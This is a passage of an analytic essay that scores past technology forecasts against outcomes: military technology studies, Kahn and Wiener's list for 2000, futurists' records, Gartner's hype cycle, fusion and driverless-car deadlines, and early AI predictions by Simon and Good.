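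O'Hanlon therefore graded 19 of the 29 technologies correctly, or 66%. On the regraded list, 24 of the 29 had advanced moderately, so a forecaster who predicted "moderate" for every technology would have scored 83%. That forecaster would have missed all three revolutionary technologies, though, while O'Hanlon caught two of them. Counting correct grades rewards people for predicting that little will change, even though that prediction is seldom useful when it is right, as it usually is.

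His score also benefits from how slowly weapons are developed. The F-35 fighter and the Virginia-class submarine were already in research or prototype form in 2000, and he admits that it is "almost too grandiose" to call his statements about such platforms predictions. He scored his own forecasts, though he was willing to mark himself down.

His worst miss was a development missing from the list. He expected computers to improve enormously but did not foresee how vulnerable armed forces would become by building them into nearly everything they operate. He now thinks this may be the most consequential development of the whole period. He also underrated robotics because he had studied the technologies one at a time. Drones emerged from several of them together, once processors were small and cheap and the wars after 2001 gave the US military a pressing reason to use drones.

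### Kott and Perconti's 81 forecasts

In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), Alexander Kott, chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, and Philip Perconti, its director, scored other people's forecasts. They searched for works from 1990 to 2000 that described the military technology of 2020, and kept five that were detailed enough to check: a news magazine article, Michael Vickers's 1996 study, O'Hanlon's book, the papers of Army After Next, and *The War in 2020*, a novel by Army intelligence officer Ralph Peters. They avoided the usual bias towards famous hits and blunders by choosing sources for their date and detail, regardless of how well the forecasts had turned out.

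Kott and Perconti drew 81 short statements from these sources, such as "a tank munition will be laser-guided". Ten senior Army scientists rated only statements in their own fields, on a scale from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and every statement received at least four ratings. Where the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti adopted the prevailing view, giving extra weight to those who knew the subject best. The average score across all 81 statements was 0.76.

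The test was easy to pass. A statement counted as entirely true if, by 2020, anyone in any technologically developed country had tested a finished system, offered one for sale or put one into use, even experimentally. No army had to adopt it in quantity. Kott and Perconti chose this rule because adoption depends on wars and politics, and they wanted to judge the technology alone. That is reasonable for planning research, but it means the 76% success rate measures capability, not deployment or transformation.

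They also dropped statements too vague to check, such as "growing role of information". They left out Andrew Krepinevich's 1992 study, which brought the idea of a military revolution to Washington, because it named no date. They set aside forecasts about how armies would fight, although they thought many were prescient. They therefore never scored the boldest claims of the 1990s.

Their treatment of caveats is less clearly lenient. If a source wrote that a technology might be available by 2020 provided research went well, they recorded this as a flat prediction that it would be. A cautious forecast therefore counted as fully right if the technology arrived on time and fully wrong if it didn't, so the score doesn't show whether the author's confidence was justified.

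The 76% is a less impressive record for people who predict revolutions than it sounds, for two reasons. O'Hanlon, a sceptic, contributed the most statements, 33 of the 81, and several of his predicted that something would not happen, for example that electromagnetic guns would not be available on vehicles or aircraft. More than a dozen of the statements also mention unmanned aircraft, so one good judgement, that drones would prove useful, was counted repeatedly. The list therefore carries much less information than 81 independent forecasts would.

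Accuracy varied a great deal by category:

| Category | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sensing and information collection | 95% |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 94% |
| Command and control | 81% |
| Weapons fired at targets out of sight | 75% |
| Protection | 67% |
| Platforms (vehicles and aircraft) | 66% |
| Weapons fired at visible targets | 50% |

The 38 statements in the three information categories averaged 87%, and the 43 in the four physical categories averaged 65%. Kott and Perconti calculated that a gap this large would arise by chance less than one time in 200, or about one time in 30 under a stricter definition of a valid forecast. Both calculations treat the statements as independent, but the drone forecasts overlap, which weakens the results somewhat.

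The paper also reports a still higher figure of 89% for statements that pointed to an active and promising direction of research. This measure is close to circular, because Kott and Perconti made the judgement themselves and led a laboratory that helps decide which directions are active. They consider their failure to count technologies that nobody forecast a far more serious limitation than any doubts about the judges. A list of forecasts can score well and still omit the most important development, as O'Hanlon's did.

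*The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* (Kott, 2019) concludes from these results that predictions up to 30 years ahead come true about 70–80% of the time. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025), written for the NATO Defense College, restates the finding as "76% or better, depending on how an accurate forecast is defined". The definition matters because other researchers used one that gives a far lower number.

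### Forecasts that had to name the right year

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues examined about 300 technology forecasts for the Pentagon's research office in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013). Each forecast named an event and a year, and it counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of that year. Mullins later used the same rule. Kott and Perconti report that about 38–39% of forecasts succeeded when the horizon was ten years or less, and 14% when it was eleven years or more.

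The two-sided rule is much harder to satisfy. Suppose someone predicted in 1990 that a device would appear in 2020, and a company began selling it in 2005. Kott and Perconti's rule counts the forecast as entirely true, but the two-sided rule counts it as a failure because the device had to appear between 2011 and 2029.

Fye and colleagues coded nine attributes of each forecast, and only two had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts with shorter horizons did better, and so did those using quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend. Forecasts that relied on experts had the largest share of events that eventually happened, but often got the year wrong. Trend lines were best at predicting timing. The same team checked 1,055 forecasts in a larger follow-up in 2012, and the trade site New Space Economy reports that shorter horizons again did better.

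Forecasts seem to lose accuracy with distance only up to a point. In a study of forecasts of ten years or more, commissioned by Open Philanthropy, Mullins found that those looking more than 20 years ahead were no less accurate than those looking ten. Her sample of 435 checked forecasts included population and economic trends as well as technology, so the result may not hold for inventions alone. She also left out 325 usable forecasts, partly because she could not establish what had happened.

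William Halal's long-running TechCast project forecasts the year when a technology will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries, a measure closer to deployment. Kott and Perconti cite Halal's own checks, which found an average error of "+3/-1 years" for forecasts made ten years ahead. If the plus sign means late, an average delay of three years is exactly at the edge of the 30% margin. That would be good performance, because adoption is harder to predict than invention. But the average error does not show how many forecasts fell inside the margin, and the project apparently relied on expert opinion to decide when a technology had reached 30% adoption.

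### Kahn and Wiener's list for the year 2000

The best-known list of long-range technology forecasts comes from *The Year 2000* (1967), in which the strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named 100 technical innovations they considered very likely before the century ended. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts from industry and universities to rate each item on a five-point scale, from "Bingo" for a remarkable prediction that came true to "What?" for one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking.

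Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that the panel judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate. The four best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, pervasive business use of computers, and satellites broadcasting directly to homes. The four worst included human hibernation, for hours or for months, and the use of nuclear explosives in mining. Andy Hines, who teaches foresight at the University of Houston, reviewed the same hundred forecasts and found that 49% had clearly occurred and another 25% had come close.

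Albright then sorted the list into nine fields. Forecasts about computers and communication were about 80% correct, and no other field did better than 50%. Kott and Perconti later found the same advantage for computers and communication in a separate set of forecasts, which covered a different century's technology and were scored by different judges.

Kahn and Wiener also gave some indication of their confidence, which few forecasters of their time did. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates behind the list. They followed it with 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Muehlhauser points out that odds of five to one mean a probability of 83%, so they must have thought each item on the main list more likely than that. If so, they expected at least 83 of the 100 to come true, and about 45 did.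 He considers this extreme overconfidence, worse than that of untrained people answering general knowledge questions. The book is ambiguous about how far they meant to predict anything, but he finds them overconfident even on a more charitable reading.

A much smaller test covered forecasts made 30 years ahead. In 1981, researchers described 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. According to Kott and Perconti, 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) had proved right by 2011. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 5% of the time, so the forecasters probably knew something, but 18 predictions are too few to tell how much.

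### Individual futurists

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author who expects technology to keep accelerating, has a heavily disputed forecasting record. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis wrote that of 147 predictions Kurzweil had made since the 1990s, 115 were correct and 12 more were "essentially correct", a success rate of 86%. The engineer and blogger Dan Luu scored the Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited and found a success rate of 7%.

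Luu thinks Kurzweil goes wrong by assuming exponential growth almost everywhere and rounding the evidence up to fit. In 2001, Kurzweil wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year, and that within ten years they would gain more than a year annually. The actual annual gain at the time was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Kurzweil later moved that second date to 2029.

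Luu took most of his subjects from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, so he did not choose them for being wrong. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% and the business futurist Patrick Dixon 10%. Several others, including Alvin Toffler, made predictions that were too vague or too far ahead to score. For contrast, Luu added people he remembered as accurate, which is a biased selection. Steve Yegge, a software engineer who had worked at Amazon and Google, scored 50%, which Luu attributes to Yegge's deep knowledge of the industry. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mostly by making very conservative predictions and betting against people who made wild ones.

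Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, reached a more favorable conclusion about a different group in *The track record of futurists seems fine*, while Luu argues that the record is poor overall. Karnofsky commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He picked them because they had thought hard about future technology and their fame did not depend on having been right. Asimov, for example, predicted in 1964 that people would use telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books. Neither Karnofsky nor Luu compares the scores with forecasts of the same events by an ordinary informed person, so neither can show how much skill a given score took.

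### Why the rates run from 14% to 87%

| Study | Forecasts | Forecast horizon | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Hanlon | 29 technologies | 20 years | Same grade when he regraded in 2018 | 66% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 statements | 20–30 years | Tested, on sale or in use anywhere by 2020 | 76% (information 87%, physical 65%) |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | Up to 10 years | Within 30% of the horizon, either side of the date | 38–39% |
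| Fye and colleagues | Same study | 11 years or more | Same rule | 14% |
| Albright | 100 innovations | 33 years | Happened by 2000, in the view of eight judges | About 45% (computing 80%, other fields 50% or less) |
| Mental health forecasts | 18 | 30 years | Right about whether it happened | 72% |
| Halal's TechCast | Not given | 10 years | 30% adoption in industrialised countries | Average error +3/-1 years |
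| Luu on Kurzweil | Wikipedia's list | Varied | Luu's strict reading | 7% (Diamandis: 86%) |

Hit rates vary most with the scorer's standard. Kurzweil's rate falls from 86% to 7% under a stricter standard, though the list of predictions hardly changes. Kott and Perconti's three measures give 76%, 81% and 89% for the same 81 statements. Kahn and Wiener's rate would rise from 49% to 74% if Hines counted the near misses as correct. These differences are mostly about wording, which is why Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, says he could learn little from these studies.

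The two-sided rule used by Fye and colleagues explains much of the lowest figure, because it counts early arrivals as failures. They found that forecasts overestimate the wait for an event about as often as they underestimate it. If the misses split the same way, about half of the 86% of long-range forecasts that failed did so because the event came early. The on-schedule rule counts early arrivals as successes, so it would raise the long-range rate from 14% to as much as 57% (14 + 43) and the short-range rate from 38% to as much as 69%. These are upper limits, because events that never happened cannot have come early. The difference in rules could account for as many as 43 of the 62 points that separate Fye and colleagues from Kott and Perconti.

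Some of the remaining difference in results comes from the level of arrival being scored. In Mullins's example, a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true because engineers had built some, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then did not. Kott and Perconti scored every statement at the level of capability. Kahn and Wiener's list mixes levels. Human hibernation needs only one success in a laboratory, but "pervasive business use of computers" requires wide deployment. None of these studies scored transformation.

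The forecast horizon matters less than the table suggests. Fye and colleagues found that accuracy dropped steeply after ten years, but Kott and Perconti's forecasts, made 20 to 30 years ahead, were far more accurate than the shortest-range forecasts in Fye's study. A long horizon makes it harder to name the right year, but it also gives an invention more time to appear, so it can help when the only question is whether something will exist by a given date.

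Every study that compared fields found that the accuracy of forecasts varied between them. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than others, though their data did not explain why. Albright suggests that by 1967 the falling cost and rising power of computing were already steady trends that forecasters could extend. Fast improvement also shortens the delay when a forecaster underestimates the performance a new system will need. Kott's work on weapons allows a rough comparison. He devised a measure of how much energy a weapon can direct at its target for its weight, and found that it has doubled about every 15 years since the 1830s, across weapons from longbows to tanks. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years. If a forecaster's estimate is half the performance needed, the system will arrive about two years late if it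 depends on chips, and about 15 years late if it depends on guns.

The mix of fields explains little of the difference between studies, however. If only one in nine of Kott and Perconti's statements had concerned information technology, their average would have been 67% instead of 76%, still well above 45%. One in nine is about the share that computing would have in Kahn and Wiener's list if its nine fields were equal in size.

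Forecasts about information technology have done better than those about heavy machinery when they claim that something new will become possible, but worse when they claim that things will stay much the same. On O'Hanlon's list, the grades for projectiles, propulsion and platforms held up in eight of ten cases, and he did well on ships and engines because he predicted slow progress. The grades for computers and communications held up in only two of four cases, because he expected too much of radio and laser links.

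### How most of the technologies arrived without the revolution

By Kott and Perconti's count, about three-quarters of the technologies forecast for 2020 existed by then, yet the promised military revolution had not come. Part of the explanation is arithmetic. A new way of fighting needs many technologies at the same time. Imagine a fighting vehicle that depends on one new technology from each of five of Kott and Perconti's categories: a direct-fire weapon (50%), protection (67%), a platform (66%), command and control (81%) and sensors (95%). If we treat these averages as independent probabilities, the chance that all five are ready is

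0.50 × 0.67 × 0.66 × 0.81 × 0.95 ≈ 0.17

or 17%. Technologies that share funding or scientific foundations tend to succeed together, which would raise the figure, but never above 50%, the rate for the weakest part. The Army's Future Combat Systems needed 18 linked systems. Kott writes that planners should have been able to predict in the 1990s that the technology was still decades away. Even the shorter delay that Robert Scales estimates, about twelve years, was enough to sink a programme that had to work as a whole.

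One forecast said that a robotic ground vehicle would serve as a scout, and seven of the nine judges who rated it called it entirely true. Over the same period, the US Army missed Congress's goal of making one-third of its ground combat vehicles unmanned. A single vehicle, tested or on sale in any advanced country, was enough to make the forecast true, but meeting the goal would have taken thousands of them in one army, doing jobs that soldiers trusted them to do.

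O'Hanlon finds that new systems such as drones and small satellites brought important changes, but only in niches, and generally did not replace older systems. Missile defence, hunting submarines and infantry combat were hard in 2000 and remained hard in 2018. Opponents also benefited from the new technology. By then insurgents could buy accurate navigation aids and encrypted communications, and the Taliban reportedly used laser sights on their rifles, so cheap electronics added less to the American advantage than the RMA's advocates had expected.

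O'Hanlon (2020), in *Forecasting Change in Military Technology, 2020-2040*, argues that technology supplies only the raw material for a military revolution, and that armed forces still have to find new ways to use it, as they did with tanks and aircraft carriers in the 1930s and 1940s. He thinks the inventions of the next twenty years are partly foreseeable from scientists' current work, but that the behaviour of large organisations is much harder to predict. The US military adapted quickly to drones because it was fighting wars in which they saved lives, but it was careless with computers and filled its weapons with software that an enemy might be able to attack.

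## Hype cycles and technologies that stayed a few years away

Most people who scored old forecasts checked whether a technology existed by a certain date. The research firm Gartner tries to forecast a later step, when organisations will use the technology widely. Every year since 1995 it has placed new technologies on a curve it calls the hype cycle and estimated how long each will take to become mainstream. Technology investors often treat the curve as a law and cite it to argue that a disappointing product will recover.

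### How Gartner places a technology

Jackie Fenn, a Gartner analyst, adapted the hype cycle curve from a 1992 article by Howard Fosdick, who had noticed that publicity for an invention peaks well before the invention becomes useful to companies. *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) describes five phases. At the "technology trigger", a breakthrough or demonstration attracts publicity, usually before anyone has a usable product. Press coverage and start-ups multiply until the "peak of inflated expectations". In the "trough of disillusionment", early trials fail in public, journalists lose interest and suppliers merge or close. On the "slope of enlightenment", companies learn where the technology helps and buy its second and third versions. The "plateau of productivity" begins when about 30% of the intended users have adopted the technology or are adopting it, so Gartner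 is forecasting deployment. Halal's TechCast project uses the same threshold.

Analysts decide each technology's position on the curve by consensus, relying mostly on the amount of hype for the left side and on performance and adoption for the right. Gartner gives no formula that connects the two sides. In The Irish Times' *Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype Cycle'*, Gartner's Mark Raskino lists stock market activity, press mentions and questions from clients among the inputs. A technology can also have different positions for different uses, as in 2003, when speech recognition was on the slope for call centres and in the trough for desktop computers.

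The label for "years to mainstream adoption" is easier to check than the position. According to GovLoop's *Gartner's 2012 Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies*, it runs from less than two years to more than ten, with a separate label, "obsolete before plateau", for technologies that Gartner expects to fail. Each label with an upper limit is a dated forecast, but "more than ten years" sets no deadline. In 2011 Gartner gave consumerization, the spread of consumer devices and services into workplaces, five to ten years, or 2021 at the latest. A year later it cut this to two to five years, or 2017 at the latest, as APMdigest's *Gartner Releases 2012 Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies* (2012) reports. In 2023 it predicted that generative AI would bring "transformational benefit" within two to five years, according to APMdigest. That sets a deadline of 2028, which the 30% margin extends to about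 2030.

Gartner issues new labels every year, so a technology can stay the same number of years away indefinitely. New Electronics' *Hype springs eternal* gives the example of sensor mesh networks, in which many small sensors pass data to one another. Gartner placed them in the trough in 2006, but a few years later it had moved them back towards the peak and put them at least ten years from use.

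Gartner's estimates of how long a technology takes to pass through the hype cycle are too broad to help much. Linden and Fenn allow two to four years for "fast-track" technologies, five to eight for normal ones and up to two decades for "long-fuse" ones. Raskino gives a range of 10 to 30 years, while Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Software Engineering, 2025* (2025) gives three to five years in many cases. Linden and Fenn also name several kinds of exception, including "phoenix" technologies such as AI, which go through enthusiasm and disappointment repeatedly, and "ghosts", which work but attract too few users. In 2003 they listed video on demand as a ghost, but it later became a normal way to watch television. Almost any history fits a model in which a technology can take anywhere from two to thirty years, skip the peak, repeat it or drop out.

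### What happened to the technologies on the charts

Few people have followed technologies from one yearly Gartner chart to the next. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, traced the 46 technologies on the energy and utilities charts from 2003 to 2009. For tidal power, solar panels and a method of turning coal into gas before burning it, they also compared Gartner's positions with counts of news articles and internet searches. They strongly criticised Gartner's approach and urged the company to base the curve on a mathematical model. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, again found inconsistencies, but they used the same 46 technologies and the same three test cases, so the two papers amount to one test. Seven years of charts are also too few to establish how many of the 46 reached wide use, since Gartner allows five to eight years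 for a normal technology.

In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), the venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed every annual edition of Gartner's main chart, the one for emerging technologies, since it began in 1995. Of more than 200 technologies, he found only about five that Gartner had spotted early and that then moved along the curve roughly as predicted, among them cloud computing and 3D printing. More than 50 appeared in only one year. Mullany concluded that the median technology does not follow the hype cycle. He argues that people think it does because they remember the technologies that succeeded and unconsciously remember old predictions as more accurate than they were.

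A later recount in CIO Wiki's *Gartner's Hype Cycle Methodology* found that about 65 of more than 250 technologies, roughly a quarter, had appeared only once. Mullany's count found a similar share, but the agreement is weak confirmation because the two reviews cover mostly the same charts. Mesh networking lasted longer than most. It first appeared in 2003 and was on nine of the next eleven charts, but it disappeared without ever leaving the trough.

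The Economist extended Mullany's work in its 2024 analysis, *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread adoption, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough do not rise again. Since at most 40% of the technologies that entered the trough could have gone on to make up that fifth, the figures imply that at least half of all the technologies entered it. At least 30% of the total therefore stayed there, more than completed the cycle. Others, such as cloud computing, solar power and social media, became widespread without a collapse in enthusiasm. Mullany, however, puts cloud computing among the few technologies that fit the cycle, which shows how much these classifications depend on judgement.

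| Review | Technologies followed | Followed the curve to wide use | Dropped out | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinert and Leifer; Dedehayir and Steinert | 46 | Period too short to tell | Not established | Not established |
| Mullany | More than 200 | About 5 (2%) | More than 50 after one year (25%) | Examples only |
| CIO Wiki | More than 250 | A handful | About 65 after one year (26%) | Examples only |
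| The Economist | Number not given | About 20% | 60% of those that enter the trough | Not given |

Some of the difference between 2% and 20% comes from Mullany's extra requirement that Gartner spot the technology early. The share of technologies that reached wide use by any route would be higher than either figure, but none of these reviews includes it.

Renaming also inflates the dropout figures by an unknown amount. Data mining was on the charts in the 1990s, and much the same activity returned as analytics and then, around 2010, as big data. If each name is counted separately, the first two look like failures, even though the idea succeeded. Military planners changed names too, but their new names often hid a lack of progress. Some successes also appear late on Gartner's charts. David Gerard, a system administrator and critic of cryptocurrency, points out that the smartphone first appeared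 in 2006, already on the slope, with no recorded peak.

The typical technology does not follow the hype cycle curve. People most often cite the curve as reassurance during the trough, which is its least justified use, because The Economist estimates that a technology there has about a 40% chance of recovery. Gerard adds that the trough is when supporters have the least evidence that the product works. Disappointment is also common among technologies that fail, so it should not raise anyone's estimate of success.

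### Fusion power

For seventy years, people have predicted that fusion power, which would generate electricity by joining light atomic nuclei as the sun does, was a few decades away. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, who chaired the first United Nations conference on peaceful uses of atomic energy, predicted that people would find a way to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. Allowing a margin for delay, that forecast expired in 1981. The Joint European Torus in England first produced a substantial amount of controlled fusion power in 1991, though it consumed far more than it produced.

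In 1976, American planners made a more careful forecast, with dates that depended on funding. They expected a demonstration power plant by 1990 with the greatest useful effort, by 2005 with a moderate effort, and never at roughly the existing level of spending. Funding later fell below even that level, so the lack of a plant is consistent with their forecast. Congress missed its own target, because it passed a law in 1980 that aimed for a demonstration plant around 2000 and then did not pay for one.

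ITER, a large international test reactor in southern France, has the clearest series of target dates. Its partners have revised the schedule several times since they signed the agreement in 2006. The table gives the scheduled dates for the start of operation and for the first use of deuterium and tritium, the fuel that would produce large amounts of energy.

| Schedule set in | Start of operation | Years away | Deuterium–tritium fuel | Years away |
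|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | 10 | – | – |
| 2010 | 2019 | 9 | 2027 | 17 |
| 2016 | 2025 | 9 | 2035 | 19 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 10 | 2039 | 15 |

A simple measure of progress is the number of years the target date slips for each year that passes. A rate of zero means the project is on time, and a rate of one means it never gets closer. Between 2006 and 2024 the start of operation slipped by 18 years in 18 years, a rate of one. The date for deuterium–tritium fuel slipped by 12 years in the 14 years after 2010, a rate of 0.86, so it came only two years closer. The first comparison slightly overstates the delay, because the 2024 schedule replaced a brief first test with the start of research on a more complete machine. Builders also installed a great deal of equipment in those years, so less physical work remained even when the target date was no closer.

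Fusion science also advanced while the dates slipped. On 5 December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser energy at a fuel capsule and produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy, the first time a controlled fusion experiment had released more energy than reached the fuel target. The facility's managers had aimed to do this by 2012. The shot demonstrated a scientific capability, but the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, so a power plant was still a long way off.

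Private companies now name much closer dates. In 2018 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a new company, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, said that a power plant could be running within 15 years. In 2023 another company, Helion, agreed to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028. The promised wait for fusion electricity has fallen from 20 years in Congress's 1980 law to 15 and then 5. But companies raising money have a reason to name early dates, and neither deadline has arrived. Commonwealth has already moved the target for getting net energy from its test machine from 2025 to 2027. Whether the 2027 and 2028 dates hold will show whether the wait has really shortened.

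### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a different case, since the public can now ride in them. Gartner's 2014 chart showed autonomous vehicles still climbing towards the peak (Dice, 2014). Companies had already begun to name dates. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. In 2013 Nissan promised several models with "autonomous drive" by 2020. In 2016 Ford promised to have large numbers of cars without steering wheels or pedals in commercial ride services by 2021.

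Companies made larger promises as the dates approached. In 2017 General Motors said Cruise, its driverless-car subsidiary, would launch a large-scale service in dense cities in 2019. In March 2018 Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, ordered up to 20,000 Jaguar cars for delivery over the first two years of production, from 2020, and said they could provide a million trips a day. In April 2019 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020.

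Driverless services arrived more slowly and on a smaller scale. Waymo opened one to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022, at night and in part of the city. California suspended Cruise's permit in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024. Ford had ended its own effort in 2022 by shutting down Argo AI, the company developing its software. Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a small number of cars and an employee in each.

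Waymo has by far the largest service in the United States. In February 2026 it reported about 400,000 paid rides a week in six metropolitan areas, or around 57,000 a day. That is 6% of the daily figure it gave in 2018 for the early 2020s, and meeting its goal of a million rides a week by the end of 2026 would raise the share to 14%. In China, Baidu reported 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025. Uber, for comparison, arranges more than 30 million trips a day worldwide. Driverless taxis now operate in some cities but have not transformed transport.

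Rodney Brooks began his yearly scorecard in January 2018, when these promises were at their height. He mostly predicted that things would happen "no earlier than" a given year. He predicted that the first driverless taxi service in a major US city, with fixed pick-up points and limits on weather and hours, would arrive no earlier than 2021, and that such services would operate in ten major cities no earlier than 2025. Cruise began a restricted service in San Francisco in 2022, and Waymo was in six metropolitan areas in early 2026, so both predictions were right and were far better guides than the dates from General Motors and Tesla.

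Predictions of this form have an advantage, however, because they stay correct for as long as nothing happens. Brooks predicted that a service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, even within a limited area, would arrive no earlier than 2032. Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024, letting passengers travel between addresses of their choice across the city. Brooks had expected a wait of at least fourteen years, and it took about six and a half. He has stressed that staff still advise the cars remotely in confusing situations, and a scorer who requires a car to manage entirely alone could leave the prediction open, but passengers get the service he described.

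Brooks attributes the missed dates to the long gap between demonstrations and useful products. The German engineer Ernst Dickmanns had a van driving itself on a motorway in the 1980s, and in 1995 a car from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for 98% of a journey across the United States. By 2016 people had been seeing working demonstrations for three decades, so these were poor evidence that a service was five years away. Their likelihood ratio for an early date was close to 1. A long record of driverless rides in ordinary traffic would have been much stronger evidence, but no company had one.

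### Never, late, or smaller than promised

A missed date can mean that the promised event never happens, that it happens late, or that something of the promised kind arrives on time but does much less or reaches far fewer people than promised. The table sorts ten promises by whether anything of the promised kind exists and, if so, when it first appeared. The year in brackets is when the 30% margin ends.

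| Promise | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bhabha, 1955: controlled fusion energy | 1975 (1981) | Late: 1991 |
| US Congress, 1980: fusion demonstration plant | 2000 (2006) | Never so far |
| ITER partners, 2006: start of operation | 2016 (2019) | Never so far; now due in 2034 |
| National Ignition Facility, about 2006: ignition | 2012 (2014) | Late: 2022 |
| Brin, 2012: public can ride in self-driving cars | 2017 (2019) | Late: 2020 |
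| Nissan, 2013: autonomous drive in several models | 2020 (2023) | On time but smaller: driver assistance |
| Ford, 2016: mass-produced car with no steering wheel | 2021 (2023) | Never: abandoned in 2022 |
| General Motors, 2017: service at scale in dense cities | 2019 (2020) | Late and smaller: 2022, since closed |
| Waymo, 2018: 20,000 cars, a million trips a day | 2022 (2024) | On time but smaller: hundreds of cars |
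| Musk, 2019: more than a million robotaxis | 2020 (2021) | Late and smaller: 2025 |

Three of the ten promises have not happened, five came late, and two came on time but smaller than promised. The counts are not a base rate, because these promises are famous and people remember many of them for failing. The mix of outcomes is more informative, with "never" the least common among the six driverless promises and the two fusion goals that did not depend on building a large plant. Only Ford's failure is final, because ITER may still start in 2034.

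All the late forecasts would still count as late if the margin were 50% instead of 30%. Brin's overran by about 60% of its forecast horizon, Bhabha's by 80%, and General Motors', the National Ignition Facility's and Musk's by more than 100%.

The two promises that were met on time but on a smaller scale are the easiest to misjudge. In October 2020 Waymo's cars had no driver, but the service covered only a few suburbs. A forecaster who had asked only whether driverless taxis would exist would have scored the 2018 promise as a success, but a city planner who had cut bus spending in expectation of a million trips a day would have made an expensive mistake.

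## AI predictions from the 1950s to the 2010s

Since the 1950s, researchers have predicted that machines would soon match human intelligence in general, and many of the dates they named have passed. Almost all of this record predates today's large language models, so it is evidence about how people forecast AI, not about what current systems can do.

### Famous claims and their dates

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon told a meeting of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that the world already had machines that could think, learn and create. He had prepared the talk with Allen Newell, a fellow pioneer of AI. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), the published version, contains four predictions for the next ten years. According to Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), they expected a digital computer to become the world's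 chess champion "unless the rules bar it from competition", to "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem", and to write music that critics would accept "as possessing considerable aesthetic value". They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs, or of statements about such programs.

In 1957, Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within 10 years. Even with a 30% margin, their forecast expired in 1970, and IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997. Gobet (2001), in *Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001)*, recalls that Simon felt vindicated and called 30 years instead of 10 a rather small error, though the wait was 40 years. But Simon was disappointed that Deep Blue won mostly by brute force, searching enormous numbers of moves, and not with the rules of thumb he had studied in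 human players. Many early researchers had believed that a program that mastered chess would have captured the core of human thought, and Deep Blue's win did not bring the understanding of intelligence they had expected.

The theorem prediction also came true late, though the exact year depends on which theorems count as important. Nobody can score the music prediction, because Simon did not name the critics whose approval would count. In the same talk he mentioned a computer at the University of Illinois whose compositions a "competent judge" already found interesting. The psychology prediction failed. Some accounts quote it only up to "qualitative statements", which would make almost any theory count, but Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote more of the sentence. Gobet writes that by the end of Simon's life, psychologists were moving from theories of this kind to neural networks and then to neuroscience.

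In an e-mail exchange (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again.

Simon's other famous claim is that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually date it to 1965, when he reprinted the essay in a book, but he made it in 1960, so its deadline was 1980. The quotation leaves out the essay's main argument, which Langlois (2002) admires in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*. Simon thought that even once machines could do any job, people would keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage, such as handling rough surroundings and serving customers face to face. His prediction about what machines could do was still wrong by a wide margin, because no machine of the 1980s could do most of what people do for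 a living.

In 1962 the British mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would be tackling the most difficult problems of science by 1978. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity within the twentieth century. By 1970 he expected it in about 1994, give or take ten years. Over those eight years, his date had slipped by 16 years. The 1965 claim is unusual because it includes a rough probability, and since that was only just above half, the miss is weak evidence of overconfidence. Good also expected the machine to use vast artificial neural circuitry, as today's leading systems do.

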